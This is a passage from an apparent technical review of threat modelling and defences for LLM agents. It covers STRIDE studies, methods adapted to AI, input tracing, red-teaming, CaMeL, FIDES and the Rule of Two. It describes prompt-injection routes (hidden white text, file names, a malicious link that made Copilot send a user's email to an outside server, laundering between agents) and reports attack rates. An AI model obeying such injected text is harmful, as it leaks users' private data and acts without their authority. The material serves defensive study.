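More detail would not fix every problem with these diagrams. Sion, Yskout and colleagues (2020), in *Security Threat Modeling*, point out that the diagrams show data only as labels on arrows, so a reader can't tell whether software treats the data as data or as code. They give SQL injection as an example of a problem this can hide. They also found that people use trust boundaries to mean different things, including a difference in privilege, the attacker's assumed position and the location of the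 machines. A boundary around the theatre's mailbox could mean that the manager owns it or that attackers can't write to it, and only the first is true.

### What analysts miss with a correct diagram

Scandariato and colleagues measured how many threats STRIDE users overlook. Over three years, 57 final-year master's students in computer science worked in teams to analyse a newspaper's online publishing system. In the first two years, ten teams found an average of 21 correct threats each, missed 39 and reported 5 incorrect ones. On average, a team overlooked 64% of the threats it should have found. In the third year, four teams analysed a version with login and access controls and overlooked 69%.

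The teams' diagrams in the first two years were correct, so the omissions came later in the process. The students had the threat trees in front of them but missed most of the threats in the trees that applied to the system. The researchers counted a threat as missed when a team gave no example of it. They did not count threats outside the trees, so the experiment did not measure how many of those the teams missed.

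Professionals might do better, although the students had more training than most practitioners at Microsoft reportedly receive. The teams' results varied widely. One found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent longer did not reliably find more threats.

The researchers got the impression that the number of threats had overwhelmed the teams. Without merging, a diagram with an average of 14 elements produced 214 possible threats. Drawing every field of an email separately would make the diagram more complete, but it would also create more checks for people who already skip many of them.

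A sequence diagram, which shows messages in the order that parts of a system exchange them, may help as much as a data-flow diagram. In *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 98 students to separate real threats from invented ones. Among students who had a sequence diagram, those who also had a data-flow diagram did not do significantly better. For the theatre assistant, a sequence diagram would show the context growing with each tool result. But the students were judging threats that someone else had listed, which is easier than noticing a missing input.

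### Methods adapted to language models

Newer methods add threats that STRIDE was not designed for, many of them from two public catalogues. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications lists ten broad risks, with prompt injection first. ATLAS, from the American research organisation MITRE, sorts attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goal at each stage, such as getting in or taking data out. In April 2025, *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov) counted 58 techniques in ATLAS, six of them specific to language models.

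These catalogues help a team identify what can go wrong, but they don't show whether its own code passes file names to the model. They also change over time. The OWASP list that Jedrzejewski and colleagues used included insecure plugins and model theft. A later version omits both and adds leakage of the system prompt and weaknesses in the numerical representations that software uses to retrieve documents.

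Several methods build on this material or on STRIDE itself:

- **Asset-based STRIDE** starts with the things worth protecting. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, describe a version for AI services in which the analyst lists data, models, processes and environments, then looks up the STRIDE threats to each.
- **ADMIn**, by Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss (2024), combines a model of how teams develop AI software with a classification of known attacks on datasets, models and inputs.
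- **ThreatFinderAI**, which von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024) present in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, asks for one main asset and one security goal. The analyst then draws the system with a set of 72 symbols, and the software suggests threats from ATLAS and two other catalogues.
- **ThreMoLIA** is a plan for a language model to draft the threat model from design documents, diagrams and earlier threat models, and to redo it when the system changes.
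- **MAESTRO**, which Ken Huang published through the Cloud Security Alliance in 2025, has the analyst list threats at each of seven layers, from the underlying model to the other agents it deals with, and then threats that cross layers.
- **Models-as-threat-actors** comes from the security company NCC Group. Brauchler (2024), in *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, advises teams to treat the model itself as a possible attacker and list everything it can read, change or call.

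Of the six, NCC Group's method depends least on a complete list of inputs. If a team assumes that someone may already control the model, it matters less whether the instructions came from an email or a file name. The team needs a list of the model's permissions, which is usually shorter than a list of everyone who can write to it. The permissions list can also be wrong, as Cline's was when a shared cache gave its agent a route to the publishing credentials. The method doesn't identify the channel that carried the instructions, so the team would not know what to filter or monitor. Brauchler gives no measurements of how well the method works.

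Evidence for ThreMoLIA is also limited. Jedrzejewski and colleagues gave ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo a description of a simple application and requested a threat model. The output included options to cover the whole system or one component, and a question about which catalogue to use. They took this as encouragement to continue, but did not measure whether ChatGPT identified the right threats. The finished tool would itself be a language-model application, and the design documents supplied to it would be input channels.

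Some other work comes closer to addressing where text originates. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 papers on attacks and defences, includes "prompt input origin" among the design choices that affect a system's security. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) analyses a healthcare assistant by treating every flow across eight security boundaries as a possible attack route. This stops an analyst from skipping a flow because it looks harmless, but only if the diagram includes that flow.

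### A law firm's case files

A method can also omit from the analysis a channel that somebody has listed. Von der Assen and colleagues used ThreatFinderAI to analyse a planned system for a law firm. The system would use a language model to draft objection letters from the firm's customer records and from case files supplied by an outside service.

The firm chose customer data as its main asset and confidentiality as its goal. The software then displayed four assets: customer information, case files, the model's input and its output. The analysts set the case files aside because these came from a third party and were therefore not directly critical to the company. Further filtering left three threats: leakage of customer data through the prompt, exposure of sensitive data in the output, and theft of data from the existing customer database.

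None of the three was prompt injection, even though outsiders were more likely to have written the case files than any other part of the input. The reason for setting the files aside makes sense when deciding which data the firm needs to keep secret, but it is also a reason to examine them more closely when assessing who can influence the model. The firm planned to remove names from prompts and have a person review each letter, which would limit the damage from an injection. But the 100,000 simulations it ran to estimate its losses included only the risks left on the list.

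An earlier test of the same tool, ThreatFinderAI, had a better result. Four experts first found 44 threats to a healthcare platform. Seven people without security expertise then analysed the platform with the tool, and the experts judged that four of the seven had found all the relevant threats. The tool's catalogue of 96 threats already covered everything the experts had found, so the test shows that beginners can pick relevant threats from a good list. They also had to discard irrelevant suggestions, and the paper gives no count of the irrelevant ones they kept.

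### The 2026 industrial trial

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues compared three methods on a real company's system and published the comparison in July 2026. They searched a database of academic papers in June 2025 and narrowed 337 results to eight studies. They chose asset-based STRIDE, ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI from these, as the approaches that suited generative AI and had been tested the most. They considered only work from established academic venues, and MAESTRO was not among the eight.

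The system receives emails from customers, reads their PDF attachments and produces market reports. Its diagram has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. The researchers examined four processes they described as AI-assisted, and the data flows into and out of them. These processes read PDFs, handle validated emails, prepare customer records and write reports. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers count only three AI-assisted components. They then matched each threat a method produced to the OWASP Top 10.

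| OWASP risk | Asset-based STRIDE | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | None | 4 processes | 4 processes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 4 processes | 3 outgoing flows | 4 processes, 3 outgoing flows |
| Supply-chain vulnerabilities | None | None | None |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 processes, 5 incoming flows | 4 processes, 5 incoming flows | 5 incoming flows, 3 outgoing flows |
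| Improper output handling | None | None | None |
| Excessive agency | None | None | None |
| System-prompt leakage | None | None | None |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Misinformation | None | None | None |
| Unbounded consumption | 2 processes | 2 processes | 2 processes |

ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI each covered four of the nine applicable risks, and asset-based STRIDE covered three. Using all three methods together would still have covered only four. ThreatFinderAI marked the most places, and the researchers concluded that it had the broadest coverage, but it covered the same risk categories as ADMIn.

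Asset-based STRIDE failed to find prompt injection partly because of how the researchers classified threats. The method includes evasion, in which an attacker manipulates outside input to change the model's behaviour or bypass the intended processing. A more generous scorer might have counted this as prompt injection. The researchers' rule was to leave a category blank when the match was unclear, which is reasonable but probably lowered the method's score.

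Finding prompt injection in all four processes also gives the company limited information. Both successful methods attached the risk to processes, so the result would be the same whether the PDF reader passed on only visible words or hidden text and file names as well. ThreatFinderAI marked the diagram's outgoing "attachment metadata" flow for disclosure and poisoning, but no method marked that flow, or any other, as a route for prompt injection.

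Seven members of the company's development team then read a report on the methods and results, and rated each method on a six-point scale for seven qualities. ThreatFinderAI had the highest average on all seven, and did especially well on identifying AI-specific threats and on the effort it would require. The team rated asset-based STRIDE and ADMIn about the same on effort, but rated asset-based STRIDE higher on finding important threats, revealing threats the team would have missed, suggesting clear remedies and fitting into existing work. The team gave every method its lowest rating for threats that involve how people use the system.

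In their written answers, the developers named prompt injection, data poisoning and disclosure of sensitive information as the most valuable findings. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener". To help them adopt a method, they wanted templates, short training sessions, clear responsibility for the work and integration with their task-tracking software.

These ratings do not closely match the coverage results. The developers rated asset-based STRIDE above ADMIn for finding important threats, although only ADMIn found the prompt injection they valued highly. The researchers suggest that ADMIn seemed less relevant because one of its three main parts concerns attacks on models, and this company rents its models. None of the developers had applied the methods, and the report they read included the coverage scores, which could have influenced them. Because the survey had only seven respondents,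 from one team, and covered a single system, it mainly shows what one company found appealing.

### Why a list of risks is the wrong yardstick

The OWASP score measures whether a method mentions known kinds of risk. Suppose the company's code has 20 input channels and its documentation omits 8. If one analyst finds all 8 and another finds none, but both write "prompt injection" beside the four processes, they get the same score. The score would also stay the same if the company later added ten more channels.

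Scandariato and colleagues' experiment has a similar limit because they counted omissions against the threat trees. The ThreatFinderAI test does too, because it compared beginners with experts who might have missed the same things. These are fair tests of whether people can apply useful existing knowledge, but they can't measure whether people discover a channel that nobody listed.

A better test, which none of the three trials ran, would start from the code. Researchers could build an application, record every route into its context, and leave some of those routes out of the documentation. They would then give analysts the documentation and count how many of the missing routes each method helped them find. They should also count false alarms, since an analyst who lists every conceivable field would otherwise get a perfect score.

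### Checking the diagram against the code

Some techniques examine the software itself instead of relying on what its designers remember. Abi-Antoun and colleagues built a tool that identifies which parts of a program call which others and compares the result with the team's diagram. It reports any connection that appears in the code but not the diagram, or the reverse.

One trial used Minesweeper, the small game that came with Windows. The diagram omitted two entry points: the Windows Registry, which stores settings, and the Game Explorer, which enforces parental controls. Minesweeper is a simple program, so a diagram of an agent with a dozen connected services could easily omit more.

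On part of a large operating system, the first comparisons found 11 matching connections, 44 that were only in the code and 30 that were only in the diagram. Most of the mismatch came from differences in how the researchers and the developer had grouped the code, which they resolved in an hour's meeting and a few emails. One surprise was that a process saved its settings by launching another program. The threat model should have included this, although it was not a security flaw.

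For a second system, the old threat model referred to program files that no longer existed. The tool produced a rough new diagram in minutes. One unexpected connection led to a function whose documentation warned against using it because of security risks, and the developers agreed to act.

The tool shows that one piece of code calls another, but not what data passes between them. Like any call graph, it could therefore reveal the theatre assistant's forgotten test address but not the attachment's file name.

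### Tracing untrusted data into the prompt

The team can use taint tracking, which follows individual values through the program, to find the file name. The tool marks each value that comes from outside, such as the mail provider's reply. When the program copies, shortens or joins a marked value, the result keeps the mark. If a marked value reaches the call to the model, the tool reports its route. The subject, preview and file name would each appear separately if the code reads them from separate properties.

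A team can look for input routes by analysing the code or by watching it run. Analysis can find a route that no test has triggered, but may also report routes that could never occur. Watching the program gives real examples but misses any route that isn't used during the observation. Faily, Scandariato and colleagues, in *Contextualisation of Data Flow Diagrams for Security Analysis*, apply the same idea at the design stage, with a method for reasoning about tainted flows in design diagrams. This method can only follow flows that someone has included in the diagram.

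Taint tracking becomes less informative once the model has responded. The model's output may depend on anything in the context, so to be safe, a tool has to mark all of that output, including every later tool request and saved note. Taint tracking also can't show that an email contains white text, because it marks the whole HTML body as a single value. It covers only the team's own code, so it would miss text that a model provider adds later.

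### Logs and marker strings

The theory of the single context suggests a simpler check. The team can log one context that the model receives and cross out everything that came through a documented channel. The team then needs to explain whatever remains, such as a line with an attachment's file name.

Marker strings make it easier to automate checks of which email fields reach the model. They are nonsense words that a tester plants in the fields of a trial email and then searches for in the model's input. One email can test thirty fields at once. Long fields need a marker at both ends because the software may shorten them, and the search should cover encoded versions of each word. A missing marker shows only that the field did not reach the model in that run.

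Some fields may reach the model only occasionally, for example when a message is too long to include in full. If a field arrives in a fraction $r$ of runs and the runs are independent, the chance that $n$ runs all miss it is

$$(1-r)^n.$$

If a field arrives in 5% of runs, the team has a 36% chance of missing it in 20 runs and would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Varying the length, format and attachments of the trial emails would probably help more than sending the same email repeatedly.

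An outside tester without access to the log has to look for markers in the model's answers. Howard's hidden quiz problem worked this way. This test is weaker than searching the log because a marker can reach the model without appearing in its answers.

Security teams also use markers to detect attacks. Brauchler describes "canary" values that developers put in the system prompt and expect to find, or not find, in the model's output. A missing canary may show that an injection has changed the model's behaviour, and an unexpected one may show that the model has revealed its instructions. He considers canaries weak controls because they cause many false alarms and a determined attacker can get around them. These criticisms apply less to a marker that a tester uses to trace inputs, because no attacker is trying to hide it.

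The measured evidence for these techniques is much weaker than the case for trying them. Abi-Antoun and colleagues' results come from ordinary software in 2006, and Howard's come from two assistants and one altered quiz. The 2026 industrial trial did not include tracing, logs or markers. A company with an application and its code could try all three techniques and publish how many channels each added to the list.

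### Red-teaming

In red-teaming, people attack the system as an outsider would. Outside testers found channels in Copilot, Rovo and Gemini that the makers had missed or misjudged. They sometimes started by asking the assistant about its own interfaces. Their reports don't give a rate of discovery.

Brauchler recommends giving testers plenty of information, including the system prompt, the expected data formats and details of every system that sends data to the model or receives data from it. He also suggests giving them access to someone who knows the design. Models respond slowly and inconsistently, so a tester who has to guess all of this will cover less in the same time. But testers who start from the team's diagram may concentrate on the channels it shows.

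A company with enough money could use two teams, one with the documentation and one without, and keep them from sharing results until both had finished. The overlap between their findings would allow the two-count estimate that can't be made from published vulnerability reports, although the estimate would be too low if some channels are easier for everyone to find.

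## Tests of designs that do not need a complete list of inputs

Tracing, logs and red-teaming can all add channels to a team's list, but none of them can show that the list is complete. A team can therefore ask what could happen if anything got in, as well as what can get in. NCC Group's advice to treat the model as a possible attacker starts from the question of what could happen. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* offers a similar rule of thumb: an attacker with a prompt injection can make an agent do anything that the agent could do for its user. Under this rule, an attacker could make the theatre's assistant read the mailbox, change the calendar, fetch web pages and save notes.

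Attacks are less likely to work on a model that is protected by filters or trained to resist them, but *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that attackers who adapt to a particular defence can get past both. Ordinary software can instead limit what an agent can do after it reads outside text, whatever the model outputs.

### Dropping to the sender's privileges

David C quotes a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's.

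The printer can send the theatre manager an email or an invitation, but can't search her mailbox or rewrite her calendar. Once the assistant has read the printer's email, it shouldn't be able to do those things either. It could still show her an answer or draft a change for her to accept. An attacker who hid an instruction in an attachment's file name would then gain little more than he could by writing to her directly.

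The rule blocks even the manager's own request. She wanted the meeting moved to a day that suits the shop, so the assistant has to read the printer's email and then change the calendar. Under the rule, it would have to stop and ask her. The rule is stricter when text comes from several people, because the assistant should keep only the privileges they all share. Its privileges must also stay reduced for as long as the text, or a summary of it, remains in the context.

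A team can apply the rule without a complete list of inputs only if the software treats text of unknown origin as if a stranger wrote it. If the software treats such text as part of the manager's request, text from an undocumented channel gets her full privileges.

### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is designed to let the agent finish more of its tasks. It builds on Willison's 2023 "Dual LLM" pattern, in which one model plans and never reads untrusted text, while a second, quarantined model reads it but has no tools. CaMeL would handle the theatre manager's request roughly as follows.

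1. The planning model receives the manager's message, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions, but no emails. It writes a short Python program that finds the printer's latest email, extracts a suitable day, fetches the opening hours, moves the calendar entry and reports back.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email, stores it in a variable and attaches a provenance label. The planning model doesn't see the contents.
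3. The program asks the quarantined model which day suits the shop. The answer, "Friday", goes into another variable, which keeps the email's label.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy against the labels. A policy could let the printer choose the day of a meeting with the printer, for example, but not let text from the mailbox go to anyone who couldn't already read it.
5. If the policy allows the call, the interpreter changes the calendar.

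Suppose the email's white text contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox. The quarantined model may follow it, but can only return text. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that an injection can change the value of a variable but can't give the planning model instructions. The attacker could make the assistant choose the wrong day, but couldn't add a forwarding step to a program that already exists. This holds whether the text was in the body, the preview or a file name, because the interpreter labels everything the mail tool returns.

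The program can contain branches, such as consulting the manager if the shop has no free day, and outside text can determine which branch runs. But if the printer replies that a colleague now handles the theatre's account and gives a new address, the program can't adapt unless the planning model included a branch for this.

### Attack rates and lost tasks

Many tests of these designs use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel software. Researchers can combine each task with planted instructions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) adapted the benchmark so that a coordinating agent hands work to specialised agents. The paper compared agents without CaMeL, agents that each used CaMeL separately, and an extended version, multi-CaMeL. The table shows how often attacks succeeded in 949 trials per model and setting.

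| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

In every attack that got past separate CaMeL agents, the coordinating agent copied text from a tool result into its message to another agent. The receiving agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its planning model read the attacker's words as instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". They prove that, under mild assumptions, securing each agent separately can't rule it out if any tool returns untrusted text. Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data separately, and its interpreter blocks tool results from being put into the instructions.

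GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so the benchmark can't show whether CaMeL would protect it from stronger attacks. The researchers also ran CaMeL without data policies, so they tested the separation of plan and data but not the check in step 4. The better argument for CaMeL is that its interpreter cannot add a step to the plan, regardless of which attacks a benchmark contains.

On a second benchmark, with 112 multi-step professional tasks, using CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the reduction was 13.4 points. Multi-CaMeL lowered the share by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models.

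Results from other tests vary widely. In *AutoDojo* (2026), nine pairings of a model with either CaMeL or a related design, DRIFT, had attack success rates of 0% to 6.4% and completed 26% to 67% of tasks when there was no attack. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss in task completion of up to 30% in the original AgentDojo tests of CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES.

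### FIDES

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, which gives each piece of data two labels. An integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result gets the stricter label of each kind. If one email is open to the manager and the printer, and another to the manager and her accountant, only the manager may read a summary of both:

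$$\{\text{manager, printer}\} \cap \{\text{manager, accountant}\} = \{\text{manager}\}.$$

FIDES can hide untrusted text in variables, as CaMeL does, but it also lets the planning model open a variable and read the text. The whole context then becomes untrusted, and the software can block consequential actions. FIDES can also query the quarantined model for a restricted answer, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. Like the print shop's opening time, this answer can be wrong but can't carry an instruction.

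With GPT-4o and no policy checks, planted instructions succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and 21 times against FIDES, which hides text in variables. With the checks on, none succeeded against either agent, so the checks provided the security. Hiding text in variables recovered some of the usefulness lost to the checks. Averaged over the four AgentDojo settings, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without checks and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% with them. Many of the failed banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies were meant to prevent.

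### Design patterns and the Rule of Two

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from one principle: once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action. They describe six ways to achieve this:

- **Action selector.** The model chooses from a fixed set of actions and never sees their results.
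- **Plan then execute.** The model commits to a list of actions before it reads any outside data.
- **Map-reduce.** A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as whether it is an invoice.
- **Dual LLM.** One model plans and another reads, as in Willison's proposal.
- **Code then execute.** The plan is a program, as in CaMeL.
- **Context minimisation.** The software removes the user's message from the context once the model has turned it into a request.

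For an email and calendar assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect a fixed plan to cover most requests, because the choice of actions should rarely depend on untrusted data. Costa and colleagues' classification of the AgentDojo tasks supports this for office work, where only 5% of tasks needed a plan that changed with the data. The figure was about 43% for banking and Slack. A fixed plan still leaves the content of each action open to attack. If the plan includes replying to an email, a planted instruction could make the assistant hide private information in the reply using characters that don't display.

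Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's "lethal trifecta" into a limit that needs no special software. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of the three properties (untrusted input, private data and outside communication) in one session until someone can reliably detect prompt injection. Meta broadens the second property to include access to sensitive systems, and the third to include the ability to change something.

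An agent that needs all three should have a human or another reliable check supervising it. Meta gives three ways to apply the rule to an email assistant. The assistant could read only email from trusted senders, work without private data, or send messages only if the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft.

Of these options, only removing the private data and controlling the outgoing messages work without a complete list of inputs, because they limit the damage from any input. Restricting the senders fails if the team forgets to filter an outside input, such as a calendar title or a web page. Meta warns that the rule doesn't prevent lesser harms, such as a misleading answer, and that a user may confirm a warning without reading it.

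### When nobody has labelled an input

CaMeL and FIDES depend on labels that someone has to assign. In their AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues labelled a data field untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but it also meant that the labels came from a complete list of the attack routes. The absence of successful attacks is therefore little evidence of what would happen if a designer missed a route.

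The default label determines what happens when a route is missed. Suppose the author of the theatre's mail tool labels the subject and body as untrusted but forgets the attachment's file name. If the software treats unlabelled text as trusted, a long file name can lead to a calendar change. Otherwise, the software blocks the change or asks the manager.

Microsoft has published conflicting defaults for the version of FIDES in its Agent Framework, a library for building agents. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), the framework treats a tool's output as trusted and public if the developer forgot to label the tool. In that post, Microsoft asks developers whether a stricter default would suit them. Microsoft's documentation gives the default as untrusted and public, but another passage there says that a tool without labels takes the combined label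 of its inputs. Under that rule, a web page fetched at the manager's request could count as trusted. A developer would be wise to test what the installed version does.

Defaulting to "public" is risky in both accounts. If nobody labels the theatre's contract folder, the software may let the assistant post a contract on a public site. The cautious default, untrusted for integrity and private for confidentiality, would block more legitimate work.

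A cautious default also can't help with text that already has the wrong label.

| Input the team missed | Default: trusted | Default: untrusted |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment's file name, with no label | Can direct protected actions | Can't direct them |
| Saved note that has lost its label | Can direct them | Can't direct them |
| Text from a forgotten test address, which the code adds to the manager's message | Can direct them | Can direct them, because it takes the message's label |
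| Tool description that an outside company has rewritten | Can direct them | Can direct them, if the design trusts all descriptions |
| Link that fills in the manager's message | Can direct them | Can direct them |

Costa and colleagues assume that the user's message, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. FIDES's guarantees therefore don't cover poisoned tool descriptions like those in Invariant Labs' experiments. A team could label every outside company's tool descriptions as untrusted, but the model reads descriptions first, so each session would begin in an untrusted context.

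Labels based on where text is stored can be wrong too. GitHub's server for agents can label material from public code repositories as untrusted and material from private ones as trusted. A customer's bug report that an employee pasted into a private repository would then be labeled trusted. Microsoft also suggests inferring labels from a tool's annotations, for example by treating the results of any tool that reaches the outside world as untrusted. This saves work, but a dishonest toolmaker could write a false annotation.

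Treating inputs as untrusted by default therefore still requires a list, but a shorter one, of what the team trusts instead of everything that might be dangerous. If the team leaves something off this list, the assistant may refuse a legitimate task, which people will notice. The remaining danger is that the team lists something it shouldn't trust.

### CoSnitch as a test case

Almost any such list would include the user's message. The CoSnitch link supplied that message, which contained instructions for Copilot to search the user's email and send what it found to an outside server. A design that treats the user's message as trusted would therefore have labeled the attacker's text as trusted.

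| Design | What happens to the attacker's request |
|---|---|
| Privilege dropping | It runs with the user's privileges until Copilot reads someone else's text, such as an email |
| CaMeL without data policies | It becomes the plan and runs in full |
| CaMeL with data policies | It becomes the plan, but a policy can block sending the email text |
| FIDES | The result depends on whether a trusted request is enough to send private data |
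| Action selector | It can choose only from the fixed actions |
| Rule of Two | It needs approval, if the team recognised that Copilot had all three properties |

Privilege dropping would help here partly by luck, because the attack read other people's emails before it sent anything. If the attacker had asked only for the user's own saved notes, the privileges might never have dropped.

The actions FIDES blocks depend on its policy. Costa and colleagues describe two policies. One allows a consequential action only in a trusted context, and the other allows data to go only to people who may read it. A designer can require an action to satisfy both policies or either one. Accepting either lets the theatre manager deliberately send a private document to someone new, which is a reasonable thing to want. Microsoft's published example for posting Teams messages accepts either, so it allows any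 post requested in a trusted context.

CoSnitch would have looked like the same kind of deliberate choice. If FIDES hid the emails in variables, the context would remain trusted after the mailbox search, and the request to send the data could go through. Requiring both conditions would block the request, because the attacker's server was not an authorised reader. A simpler agent that put the emails into its context might also have blocked the request, because the emails would have made the context untrusted.

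Methods that trace an instruction to its source have the same weakness. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Guides the Agent?*, use a model's internal attention to find the text that led to a tool call, then check whether whoever supplied the text had enough authority. Their method caught 93.4% of unauthorised calls and wrongly flagged 6.7% of legitimate ones. But it would probably have attributed the CoSnitch request to the user and allowed it, because it assumes the user is trustworthy.

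Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that most of their patterns don't stop injections in the user's prompt. Yet their email case study excludes direct injection because users gain nothing by attacking their own assistants. CoSnitch shows that this reasoning is incomplete, since the user may not have written the text in their message. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the related point that credentials can give an agent access without establishing which actions anyone authorised.

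Some limits on actions would have helped even with the wrong label:

- **Restricting web requests.** Meta suggests that an agent should fetch only addresses returned by trusted sources, not ones it has constructed. Copilot constructed the address that carried the stolen data.
- **Keeping private data out of web requests.** Software could block any outgoing address that contains text from the mailbox, regardless of who asked for it.
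- **Asking for approval.** A request that showed the destination and the data would have given the user a chance to refuse. The CoSnitch prompt kept running after the user closed the tab, when nobody would have been there to approve anything.
- **Connecting fewer accounts.** Varonis recommends removing connections that people don't need. If the user hadn't connected Gmail, the link couldn't have reached it.

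All of these would also restrict the real user, who might have a good reason to send part of an email to a new website. Microsoft could have labelled text from a link as untrusted until the user pressed Enter. That would have been less intrusive, but the designers would have had to know that a link could submit a prompt.

### Approvals and engineering work

Benchmarks can overstate the drawbacks of these designs. Kolluri and colleagues point out that ordinary agents often ask a person to approve consequential actions, while benchmarks let an undefended agent act as if it had unlimited approvals. They propose measuring the share of tasks an agent completes with at most $k$ approvals per task. At $k = 0$, the agent has to comply with every policy without any approvals.

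By this measure, labels can save work, because the software requests approval only for actions it can't show to be safe. On AgentDojo, basic label tracking reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing task completion. The researchers' agent, Prudentia, gives the planning model the labels and policies so that the model can avoid unnecessary violations. Compared with FIDES, Prudentia reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 and completed up to 9% more tasks without any approvals.

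Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text, which then counts as trusted. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. But the user can judge only what she sees. If the theatre manager endorsed the printer's email, she would also endorse its line of white text. Kolluri and colleagues measured approvals in runs without attacks and assumed that users would say yes, so their results don't show how often people would endorse a malicious email.

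*FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to the command line, where software often can't tell in advance what a command will do. The system runs each command in a sandbox and records which files and websites the command reads. It holds back changes to files until it has checked them, and blocks web requests that break a policy. The researchers compared it with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee that an action was safe.

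| Test | Reduction in approvals per completed task | Loss in task completion |
|---|---:|---:|
| 17 office-type tasks | 5.8 times fewer | 7.9 points |
| Terminal-Bench, a command-line benchmark | 22.5 times fewer | 9.7 points |

In a separate test without any approvals, none of 19 attacks succeeded, even when the researchers assumed that the attacker fully controlled the model's output after the injection. This comes close to directly testing what could happen if anything got in, because the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the injected text is. It still depends on correct labels, and Kim and colleagues also assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy.

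Users might also review permission requests more carefully if they received fewer of them. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users approve about 93% of the permission requests in Claude Code and pay less attention as requests accumulate. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, so the figure doesn't show that users would approve 93% of attacks.

The engineering work grows with the number of tools. A developer adding a server to Microsoft's experimental labelling system has to describe each tool's output format, write a function that labels the output, and write or choose a policy. A server with 20 tools could need up to 60 pieces of work, and a mistake in any of them could weaken the protection. Support in GitHub's command-line agent is also experimental and covers only some tools.

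CaMeL has similar requirements. Its planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any of it, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add full descriptions of the output formats to both benchmarks. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than lightweight defences because its programs are usually longer than an ordinary tool request.

Microsoft's framework has a dry-run setting that tracks labels without enforcing policies, so developers can see which actions the policies would block before they turn enforcement on. If the theatre's developers also recorded every item that arrived without a label during a dry run, they could find some of the inputs missing from their diagram.
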